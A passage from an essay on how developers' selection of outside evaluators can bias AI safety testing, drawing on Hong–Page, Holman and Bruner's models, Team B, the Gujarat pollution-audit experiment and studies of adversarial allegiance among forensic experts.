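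Clean results are also less reassuring when the two teams tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose there is a 50% chance before testing that the model has the flaw, and neither team finds it. The chance that the flaw is there is then about 8% if the teams' misses are independent and 18% if they correlate at 0.6. In the second case, a developer who treated the tests as independent would understate that chance by more than half.

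Evaluators' judgments can become more correlated when they talk to each other. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled communities of researchers who share results over networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that a community where everyone talks to everyone sometimes settles permanently on the wrong hypothesis, while a sparsely connected one does so less often but takes longer to agree. His example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which researchers may have abandoned too early because the rival theory about acid spread so quickly. Sarita Rosenstock, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner later found that the effect disappears for many settings of the model, such as larger communities. Zollman's result is therefore weak support for keeping evaluators apart in general. The variance formula gives a simpler reason for evaluators to write down their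 own estimates before comparing notes.

### The Hong–Page theorem

People who argue for diverse teams often rely on a mathematical result that Hong and Page published in 2004 in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their example is an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and then hires either the 20 with the highest scores or 20 at random. They gave conditions under which the random group does better.

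Their simulation places 2,000 points on a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a rule made of three step sizes, each between 1 and 12. The rule (1, 4, 11), for instance, checks the points one, four and eleven places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to an improvement. In a group, when one solver gets stuck, the next starts from that point, and the search ends only when they are all stuck.

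| Group | Ten best | Ten random |
|---|---|---|
| Steps up to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| Steps up to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

The scores are averages over 50 trials. The best solvers tended to have similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places. With steps of up to 12, the random group's lead shrank from about two points to one when Hong and Page enlarged the groups from 10 to 20.

The random group had to overcome only a small difference in ability. In one typical run, the best individual solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. An organisation that hired people at random to test AI models for dangerous biology skills would face a much bigger gap in ability.

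Hong and Page also proved a theorem with four assumptions: no solver ever moves to a worse solution, no solver always finds the best solution, wherever one solver gets stuck another can find an improvement, and one solver is better than all the rest. Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random will outperform the best N₁ of another N drawn at random. This happens because the best members of a huge pool will all be copies of the single top solver, which sometimes gets stuck, while a large enough random group will contain, for every sticking point, someone who can make progress from it.

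The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs an extra assumption that no two solutions have the same value, and even then she thinks it shows very little. Her example has six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly select all six. Ten thousand throws will select the best solver more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of one solver. The six together do better than the fifty copies because copies of an algorithm all do the same thing, so the extra ones add nothing.

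Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's simulation but attributed the result to randomness. When she assembled the most diverse groups possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

Her critics accept some of this. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and thinks she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. But he finds considerable value in her point about randomness. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends diversity as the cause but adds that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it. Conor Mayo-Wilson concludes only that the model refutes the idea that choosing the best individuals must logically produce the best team.

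Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski replicated the work. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, they conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not provide reliable evidence of when. In *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022), they argue that the task is too simple to compare diversity with ability. This seems right, because the values on the circle are random, so a solver cannot understand anything about one problem that would help with the next. That kind of understanding is a large part of what people mean by expertise.

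So the theorem is a poor reason to prefer random evaluators to skilled ones. A simpler observation in the paper is more useful: a group gets stuck only where all of its members do, which is the same idea as the joint-miss calculation above. But Hong and Page assume that somebody in the population can always find an improvement, an assumption that fails when everyone shares a bias. The solvers in their model also adopt a better solution as soon as one of them finds it, but a developer with a launch date may not.

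### Demographic and cognitive diversity

Hong and Page model differences in how people approach a problem, and they warn against assuming that these are the same as differences of race, gender or age. Peters (2021), in *Hidden figures*, defines cognitive diversity as differences in information, perspective, experience, education or thinking style that are relevant to the task. Demographic diversity consists of differences in how people socially identify themselves and others, for example as female, liberal, Jewish or a mathematician.

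Evaluators from different backgrounds often hold different assumptions because they have had different experiences. But two evaluators from different continents may have learned the same methods in the same laboratory and use the same questions to test a model, while two colleagues with nearly identical backgrounds may disagree completely about whether a simulated test predicts what a model will do in real use. The two colleagues are more useful for correcting a bias about the value of simulated tests.

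Demographic diversity may help even when it brings no new information. Peters describes a study of mock juries in which white jurors in racially mixed groups raised more new facts about the case, made fewer errors and noticed more missing evidence than those in all-white groups. In another study, people who expected to join a homogeneous group prepared less thoroughly. Katherine Phillips, a social scientist who worked on several of these experiments, explains that people expect those who resemble them to agree with them, and so think less carefully.

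However, in a study of 97 teams, gender stereotypes made some members wrongly seem more competent. Those members had too much influence, and the more a team relied on them, the worse it did. Phillips and her colleague Ashli Carter also argue that visible differences hurt a group when its members compete or feel threatened. A developer's staff may well feel threatened by an evaluator who could delay their launch. They might prepare more carefully for the evaluator's visit and then listen to her less, though none of these experiments tested anything like this.

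Peters suggests that some groups do best when members know there are differences among them but not who differs from whom. His argument concerns features people can conceal, such as political views or religion. Something similar might work for reviews of AI models. If a developer received several critics' objections without names attached, it would have to judge each on its content.

### When dissent does harm

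Longino wrote that communities must cultivate dissenting voices, not merely tolerate them. Hicks asks in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values* whether scientists must then cultivate racist and sexist colleagues, with Nazi race scientists as the extreme example. Such scientists certainly have a different point of view, and Longino's conditions, read neutrally, exclude nobody because of their values. Kristen Intemann independently raised a version of this puzzle as a criticism of what she calls "Millian" accounts of science.

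The most common reply is that racist scientists have lost their standing by ignoring criticism of their work (a failure of what Longino calls "uptake"), much as she said of creationists. Hicks doubts that this will settle real disputes. Checking whether someone has responded adequately to decades of technical criticism takes time and specialist knowledge, and the accused can dispute the method or claim that their opponents are the ones refusing to engage. The reply also misplaces the objection, which is to a Nazi's views and would still apply if he answered every criticism promptly.

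Rolin instead appeals to tempered equality. Racist and sexist ideologies deny people intellectual authority because of who they are, so a community committed to equal authority need not tolerate them. Hicks agrees, but thinks this answer openly relies on social equality, a controversial value, and gives up the claim to neutrality. Kirstin Borgerson keeps the neutrality and accepts that bigots will get to express their views. An anonymous reviewer suggested to Hicks that Longino's conditions might describe only what makes a community objective, and that it may sometimes be right to accept less objectivity to prevent harm. Hicks replies that judging the harm again relies on that controversial value.

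Hicks's own proposal is milder than censorship. Funders and journals would raise the burden of proof for research that threatens serious harm, and raise it further when they foresee more harm.

Insincere dissent is a different danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how opponents of limits on fossil fuels exploited the complexity of climate research to spread doubt about it. In a 2018 book on dissent, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that the usual criteria for identifying harmful dissent are flawed. Scientists would save effort if they could identify and ignore insincere critics, but they argue that scientists would do better to make their own community more trustworthy.

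Both debates matter for AI evaluation, even if no evaluator is a bigot or a fraud. Any developer can claim that an unwelcome critic has misunderstood its tests or ignored its replies, and sometimes this will be true. But if the developer also decides which critics have lost their standing, Longino's fourth condition fails, so somebody else would have to decide. A safety team also can't investigate every warning in the week before a launch. Hicks's idea of adjusting the burden of proof to the likely harm suggests how to choose which ones to pursue. Following up a false alarm usually takes the company some time and money, while ignoring a true one could hurt people who had no say in the release. A developer should therefore ask for less proof from an evaluator who reports a danger than from one who reports none.

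## How a developer's choice of critics can preserve its bias

Longino's conditions concern how a developer should answer its critics. But a developer that pays for outside testing also chooses many of those critics. Several formal models, most by the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, suggest that this choice can preserve a bias even when every critic is honest.

### One researcher who never changes course

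Holman and Bruner's *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015) adds one biased agent to Zollman's network model of honest researchers. In Zollman's model, each researcher gives patients whichever of two treatments she currently thinks better and counts the successes. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. The biased agent's results tend to favour the worse treatment, and the agent keeps producing them whatever the others find. Holman and Bruner conclude that this one agent prevents the community from ever converging on the truth.

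For example, suppose patients recover 50% of the time without treatment and 45% of the time on a drug, but the biased agent's trials always show 60% recovering on it. A researcher has seen 300 honest results and 100 biased ones. Her pooled estimate for the drug is 48.75%, so she rightly stops using it. That also stops her producing honest data about the drug, while the biased agent continues his trials. After another 100 of his results, her estimate is 51%, and she starts prescribing the drug again. Results from her own patients then bring the estimate back down, and the cycle repeats.

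One of the two solutions Holman and Bruner explore is to let researchers learn whom to trust, which changes the network. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), Holman and Bruner also found that honest researchers do best when they are well connected to one another, and that they can detect the biased agent more easily when each trial is large. In the example, an honest trial of ten patients would show six or more recoveries about a quarter of the time, so a 60% result raises no suspicion. An honest trial of 100 patients would show 60 or more only about once in 500 tries.

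This remedy depends on the researcher's own beliefs being roughly right. If nine people in a group of ten share a bias, the unbiased tenth person's results will look strange to the others, and they will learn to ignore her. A safety team that trusted evaluators according to how often they agreed with it would make the same mistake. O'Connor and Weatherall also found that some seemingly reasonable rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

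### Funding people who already agree

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that a company can bias a field even if nobody produces skewed results. In the 2015 model, the biased agent does produce them. Their example is a class of drugs for arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. Arrhythmias set off most heart attacks, and many cardiologists believed that suppressing them would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could make an arrhythmia worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group judged drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, working separately, measured whether the irregular beats went away, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

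Drug companies funded researchers of the second kind and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present. When Winkle found potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Suppressing arrhythmia gradually became the default measure of success, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

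Morganroth advocated the same methods before and after he worked with industry, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner think the main cause was selection, though they don't deny that there were conflicts of interest. The companies funded people with a convenient method, the funding made those people productive, and their productivity made them influential.

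To rule out unconscious corruption, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers whose funding cannot affect their judgement. Their simulation changes Zollman's model in three ways. Researchers run different numbers of trials. They use different methods, so a drug can look better by one researcher's measure than by another's. Researchers also occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the method of an existing member, most often a productive one. Giving no treatment succeeds 50% of the time, and giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug appear to succeed more than 48% of the time.

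The extra trials influence colleagues now and attract trainees later. If everyone runs about 75 trials a round and the company gives four of the 20 another 100 each, those four will train 37% of newcomers instead of 20%. In the simulations, even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts lowered the likelihood further.

The company had no such power when all the researchers used the same method, because it had no basis for preferring some over others. This complicates the arguments of Kitcher and Longino, since the variety of methods a community needs to escape a shared bias also lets a funder choose which researchers to support.

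*Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) objects that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out, which no real company could. In the paper's own model, which runs for 400 rounds with 100 scientists, the company has to learn this by trial and error. It could still keep the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and with enough variety in their methods it moved them to the opposite conclusion. The paper also cites reviews of real drug studies, which found that industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product significantly more often than independent ones do, yet score at least as well on standard checks of quality. Checking each study for mistakes would therefore probably not reveal the bias.

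### Renewing the lenient evaluators

The same thing could happen to evaluators of AI models. Suppose ten of them test a model that has a real flaw. Five are strict and each flags the flaw with probability 0.8. The other five are lenient and each flags it with probability 0.3. An evaluator picked at random therefore flags it with probability 0.55. The developer renews only the contracts of those who did not. On average one strict evaluator and 3.5 lenient ones remain, so the chance that one of them flags the next such flaw is

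(1 × 0.8 + 3.5 × 0.3)/4.5 = 0.41

After a second round it is 0.34, although no evaluator has changed her judgement.

A developer can favor lenient evaluators in good faith. If its staff believe the model is safe, they see an evaluator's warning as an error and dropping that evaluator as quality control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Torsten Wilholt argues that every choice of method trades false alarms against misses, and that researchers make this trade according to how bad they think each error would be. A strict evaluator and a lenient one may therefore both be competent but disagree about how bad each error would be.

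The public would see only that outsiders had tested the model. Suppose the developer hires three evaluators for each release. If they came from the original mix, all three would miss the flaw about 9% of the time. After two rounds of renewals, all three would miss it 29% of the time. Suppose also that there was a 50% chance of a flaw before testing and that evaluators never raise false alarms. Three clean reports should then lower that chance to 8% with the original mix, but only to 23% after the renewals. A reader who relied on the evaluators' original reputation would still assume 8%, and so would be far too reassured.

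How far and how fast the figure falls depends on how many critical evaluators the developer drops and who replaces them. If it dropped only half of those who flagged the flaw, the figure would fall to 0.51 and then 0.47. If it filled every vacancy from an outside pool with equal numbers of strict and lenient evaluators, the figure would settle at about 0.44. But if newcomers learned the work from the evaluators who had kept their contracts, as in Holman and Bruner's model, the figure would keep falling towards 0.30.

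### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can also mislead people without influencing the research. Weatherall and colleagues modelled the tobacco industry's response to evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1954 an industry committee sent almost 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that promoted the more favourable research. In the model, scientists study a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one. Policy makers, who start sceptical, hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees everybody's results but passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse.

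The propagandist passes on only genuine results. Even so, in many simulations the scientists became more than 99% confident of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. If the new treatment works for 55% of patients, an honest study of ten patients will show success in fewer than half of them about 26% of the time. Twenty scientists will then give the propagandist about five misleading studies per round. With 100 patients in each study, the proportion of misleading studies falls to 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%.

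Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists and when studies were large. Adding scientists to the field did not reliably help, because policy makers who still heard from the same few gained nothing, while the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. The propagandist could also run his own studies and publish only the ones he liked, which worked best when each study was as small as possible. But sharing other people's results was often more effective and cost less.

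A three-day test of an AI model, like a small study, will often miss a flaw that exists. If ten outside teams each had a 30% chance of catching a flaw, about seven would report not finding it. A developer could quote those seven reports accurately and leave out the other three.

Choosing research topics can have the same effect. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, because evidence of other causes made smoking look less important. An AI developer could likewise fund excellent outside work on one danger and none on another.

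### When the outsiders bring their own bias

So far the outside critics have been too lenient, or the developer has quoted only the lenient ones. But whoever picks the critics can also pick ones who are too harsh, as happened in a famous review of American intelligence.

In the mid-1970s, US intelligence agencies regularly produced a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought these estimates understated Soviet progress and proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data. George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, agreed in 1976. Two outside groups studied technical questions. A third, the one people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives. The historian Richard Pipes led it, and its members included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz.

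Its members explained their selection in their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). The organisers had deliberately chosen analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, and asked them to see whether they could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates implied. The analysts had at most twelve weeks, which they called clearly insufficient.

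Team B mainly criticised the agencies for "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the agencies assumed that the Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence. Team B also accused the agencies of relying too heavily on technical sensors and judging each weapons programme in isolation. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted global dominance, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might pose a threat that peaked between about 1980 and 1983.

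Much of this looks wrong in hindsight. No Soviet attack came in those years, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976, so its own estimates had been too high in that respect, even though Team B had criticized them as too low.

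Team B still has defenders. Pipes answered the critics in 1986 in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) maintains that some of the faults Team B identified still weaken American assessments of adversaries. Mirror-imaging is a real error and the kind of hidden assumption that Longino wanted outsiders to expose. Warsaw Pact plans that became public after the Cold War provided for fighting with nuclear weapons. This supports part of Team B's account, although planning for such a war doesn't mean expecting to win it. Team B could have been right about a flaw in the agencies' reasoning and still have misjudged the size of the threat.

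The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in 1978 without ruling on whose estimates were correct. It considered outside review legitimate and found that the two technical teams had contributed constructively, with give-and-take on both sides. It found little give-and-take on Soviet objectives, and concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome there. It also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate prestigious opponents. In separate comments, Senator Gary Hart went further, calling the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

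The difference between the teams may be due to what they argued about. Both sides could check technical claims, much as a developer and an outside red team can check whether an attack on an AI model works, but each side could keep its assumptions when the dispute was about intentions.

Selecting critics for their views also makes their verdict less informative. Suppose a panel would call a threat underestimated 95% of the time when that is true and 90% when it is false. If the panel calls the threat underestimated, someone who had thought that 50% likely should now think it only about 51% likely. The panel's arguments may still be worth reading, as Team B's were. A clean report from an evaluator who hardly ever flags anything is uninformative for the same reason.

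### Remedies that follow from the models

These models suggest several ways to stop a developer from selecting its critics. The most direct is to assign evaluators at random, so that an evaluator's findings don't affect whether she works again. In the renewal example, the chance that an evaluator flags the flaw would then stay at 0.55. Economists have tested a combination of these methods on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

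Random assignment has to replace the developer's choice of evaluators, not just supplement it. In the simulations by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, all the scientists reached the truth when their only funder chose whom to fund at random. When a company also funded them, they took longer to agree and in some runs never did. They add that most proposals for research lotteries first screen applicants for quality. Whoever screened AI evaluators could reintroduce the bias that the lottery was meant to remove. The lottery would also be small, since only a few dozen organisations do this work and fewer can test for specific abilities such as biological weapons skills. If all of them share the developer's assumptions, choosing among them at random won't correct the bias.

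Developers could instead pay into a common fund, but the independent body that spent it would still need a way to choose evaluators. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their model and had it support the most productive researchers. This made the bias worse, because company money had helped make those researchers productive. The community did much better when the funder ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. A fund for AI evaluation could have the same problem if it favoured groups with long experience of testing new models, since developers decide who gets that experience. But ignoring all developer-funded work would exclude much of the evidence of who is competent. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also doubt that a funder could reliably find out which work a company had supported.

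A fixed panel, whose members serve a set term whatever they find, would protect strict evaluators from dismissal, but it would also protect incompetent ones. Much depends on who appoints the panel. After Team B, the Senate committee recommended that panels broadly represent expert opinion and that whoever commissions them monitor them more closely. A mixed panel also needs a rule for disagreement. If five strict evaluators each independently raise a false alarm about 20% of harmless models, at least one will object to 67% of those models. A developer that had to stop for every objection would hold back most of its harmless models, while one free to overrule objections could carry on as before.

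Regulators could also prescribe the tests, leaving developers fewer methods to choose from. Beyermann (2025) argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that the rules for bringing drugs to market limit industry's power to bend research in this way, because they reduce the diversity of methods. The drawback is that an error in the prescribed test would affect everyone's results.

Publishing all results could counter selective sharing, but only if somebody registered each test before it began, so that readers could see which ones had produced no report. Weatherall and colleagues recommend paying for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or having scientists combine small studies before publishing, so that nobody can pick out the misleading ones. For AI models, that would mean fewer, longer tests. However, publication does not correct for who ran the tests. After two rounds of renewals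 in the example above, a developer could publish every report in full, and two-thirds of those reports would still miss the flaw.

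## Experiments and field studies on auditors, expert witnesses and dissenters

The models of how companies select their critics imply that a developer should not choose its own evaluators. That conclusion depends on the models' assumptions, and no experiment appears to have assigned evaluators to AI developers at random. In other fields, researchers have varied who hires an auditor or expert and measured how the findings change. The most informative of these experiments took place in India, where the researchers could also check whether the auditors were right.

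### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the court set rules for audit firms. A firm could inspect the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and it could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports. These safeguards largely failed. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably filed reports without taking all the measurements.

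*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers left about half of 473 plants under the old system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits, a process the researchers call back-checks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

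Near the end of the experiment, the colleges back-checked plants in both groups. At plants that chose their own auditors, 59% of the back-check readings for particulate air pollution exceeded the legal limit, but only 7% of the auditors' readings did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
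|---|---|---|
| Plant chose its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the auditors whom plants had chosen falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Under the old system, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the reform removed about 70% of that gap.

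Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reformed one. So the improvement did not come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. In the selection models nobody has to change her judgement, but in Gujarat the same firm reported differently depending on who had hired it. The estimate is less certain when it also uses the back-checks to adjust for each plant's actual pollution.

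When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at comparison plants (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.40). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty comparison plants, and it falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

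The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions in pollution, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Better information changed a plant's conduct mainly where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences.

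### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They also doubt that every part would work alone. Paying auditors from a central pool would achieve little if plants could still shop around for a lenient one. Back-checks would have little effect if a reputation for leniency still brought auditors business, and randomly assigned auditors would not take measurements if the fee didn't cover the cost.

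The accuracy bonus started a year after the other reforms, which gives some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This was not a randomised comparison, so something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also matter by themselves. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants still under the old system, where they had not expected checks.

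The experiment is therefore strong evidence for changing who chooses and pays auditors while also checking their work, but much weaker evidence for any one of these changes alone. It does not justify expecting the 80% reduction from a law that only assigned AI evaluators at random, or only paid them from a common fund.

Duflo and colleagues put the package's extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years may have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

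### Experts who believe their own biased judgements

An auditor who makes up a pollution reading knows it is false. An AI evaluator is more likely to be making a difficult judgement in good faith, such as whether a model's odd behaviour in a simulation would happen in real use. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists make similar judgements when they assess how dangerous an offender is.

Opposing experts often disagree in court. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues studied 23 Texas sex offenders whom experts for both sides had scored on a test of psychopathy. Agreement between the two sides' scores was only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. But lawyers may hire experts who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that data from real cases cannot show why experts are partial, because nobody assigned the experts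 to sides at random.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, solved this problem with a deception. They offered experienced clinicians a two-day workshop on risk assessment in exchange for some paid consulting. Weeks later, each of the 108 clinicians in the study met a real attorney and scored the same four offenders' files. Some thought they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

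Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to score the offenders as more dangerous than did those who thought they worked for the defence. Researchers call this bias towards the side that hired the expert *adversarial allegiance*. The largest gap between the two groups' average scores was 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that size, if the scores followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give the offender a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert would 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

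The effect was larger on the PCL-R, a 40-point checklist of psychopathic traits that requires much interpretation. According to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), in the three cases with a clear effect on this test, more than a quarter of pairs of opposing experts differed by over six points in the expected direction. Chance should produce such a gap only 2% of the time. The effect was smaller on the Static-99R, which experts score largely from recorded facts such as age and previous convictions. Allegiance probably also affects a reviewer's opinion of a risk report more than an automated test of an AI model, since the opinion leaves far more room for it.

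The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert was biased. But the experts were poor at recognising their own bias. In PBS's *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?*, Murrie recalled that they all thought allegiance was a problem but "almost nobody thought that it was their problem". Older clinicians suspected younger ones, and state employees suspected private practitioners. Asking evaluators to declare whether their client has influenced them would therefore reveal little.

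In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave participants information about a company and assigned them to a side with an interest in its value. The participants' public valuations favoured their own side, and so did their private judgements, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

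This result is compatible with the Gujarat experiment, where paying for accuracy appeared to help. The auditors there could report accurately whenever they chose to, by writing down what they measured, whereas the laboratory participants did not know that their judgement was off. Rewards and penalties can stop an evaluator from hiding what she knows, but an evaluator who sincerely misjudges the evidence needs to have no side in the first place, or to have somebody without one check her work.

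### Later tests of allegiance

Attempts to reproduce the allegiance effect in other kinds of judgement have had mixed results. Melanie Sauerland and colleagues produced it by sending mock experts letters from the defence or the prosecution in a case that depended on a witness's credibility. Arbiyah and colleagues used the same materials and did not find the effect.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested this again with 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Each participant received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, then read the same ambiguous file about suspected child sexual abuse and rated how likely the allegation was to be true, from 0 to 100. The defence group gave the lowest ratings, averaging about 20, and the group working for the alleged victim's lawyer averaged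 about 27, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The researchers also scored the evidence each participant considered most important, from −1 if all of it favoured the defence to +1 if all of it favoured the alleged victim. The two sides differed by a small amount, 0.19, which was only just statistically significant. Participants hired by the defence also found the case easier to judge than those hired by the court, perhaps because the defence's letter gave them only one side of it. That letter makes the results harder to interpret, because participants may have been loyal to a client or may just have remembered the arguments they read first.

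The second possibility matters as much as the first for AI evaluation. A developer usually briefs its evaluators on how the model works and what its own tests found, so even an evaluator with no financial stake could give too much weight to the evidence the developer considered important.

Half the participants in this experiment used a method that Richards Heuer devised for intelligence analysts. They listed the evidence in a table, marked whether each item fitted each hypothesis, and favoured the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they chose. Sauerland and colleagues had also told participants to consider both sides, but this did not remove the bias. A developer should therefore not expect giving its safety team a checklist for avoiding bias to replace an outside reviewer.

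The experiment was weaker than Murrie's. More than half of the participants were students, and the researchers reduced their planned sample from 206 because too few people knew enough about the subject. These studies show that allegiance is a real risk, but its effect is not a constant that one could subtract from every evaluator's report. Otzipka and Volbert describe an experiment by Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter in which the bias appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. The evidence on many important questions about AI models is similarly ambiguous.

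Experts who agree on a score can also favour their client in how they present it. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey that asked evaluators how they would present a Static-99R result. Those who worked for the defence preferred five-year reoffending rates based on ordinary offenders, and stressed the uncertainty. Those who worked for the prosecution preferred ten-year rates and comparison with high-risk offenders. Each choice can be defensible. OpenAI had a similar choice when it decided how to count Astra's refusals on laboratory questions.

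In the same survey, state agency evaluators reported results more like prosecution evaluators than like defence evaluators. Murrie has suggested that court-appointed experts could reduce allegiance because neither side hires them, but the survey suggests that a public employer alone may not be enough. A government institute might also lean towards its ministry's interests, whether these favour caution or the national AI industry.

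### Factory inspections, credit ratings and drug trials

The experiments above are small or come from a single place. Larger studies of real audits have less control over who works for whom, but their findings are similar. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand buying its goods did. They also reported fewer when a team member had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when it was all male.

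These audits were not assigned at random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe. The finding about payment is still plausible because it agrees with the Gujarat experiment. The finding about repeat visits is harder to interpret, because a returning auditor may have become too friendly with the managers or may overlook the same problems again.

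Payment reform would not remove the effect of team make-up. A team of well-paid, randomly assigned auditors could still miss violations if it lacked training or if all its members approached the workers in the same way. For AI, this favours assigning mixed teams and checking their skills, as well as changing who pays them.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit-rating agencies, whose ratings tell investors how likely a borrower is to default. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose. John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied a single agency, where one team issued ratings and another monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team, which was further from the business side, judged complex debt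 securities more accurately. So a company may be able to reduce bias by keeping some of its own staff away from sales, though they would still work for the company.

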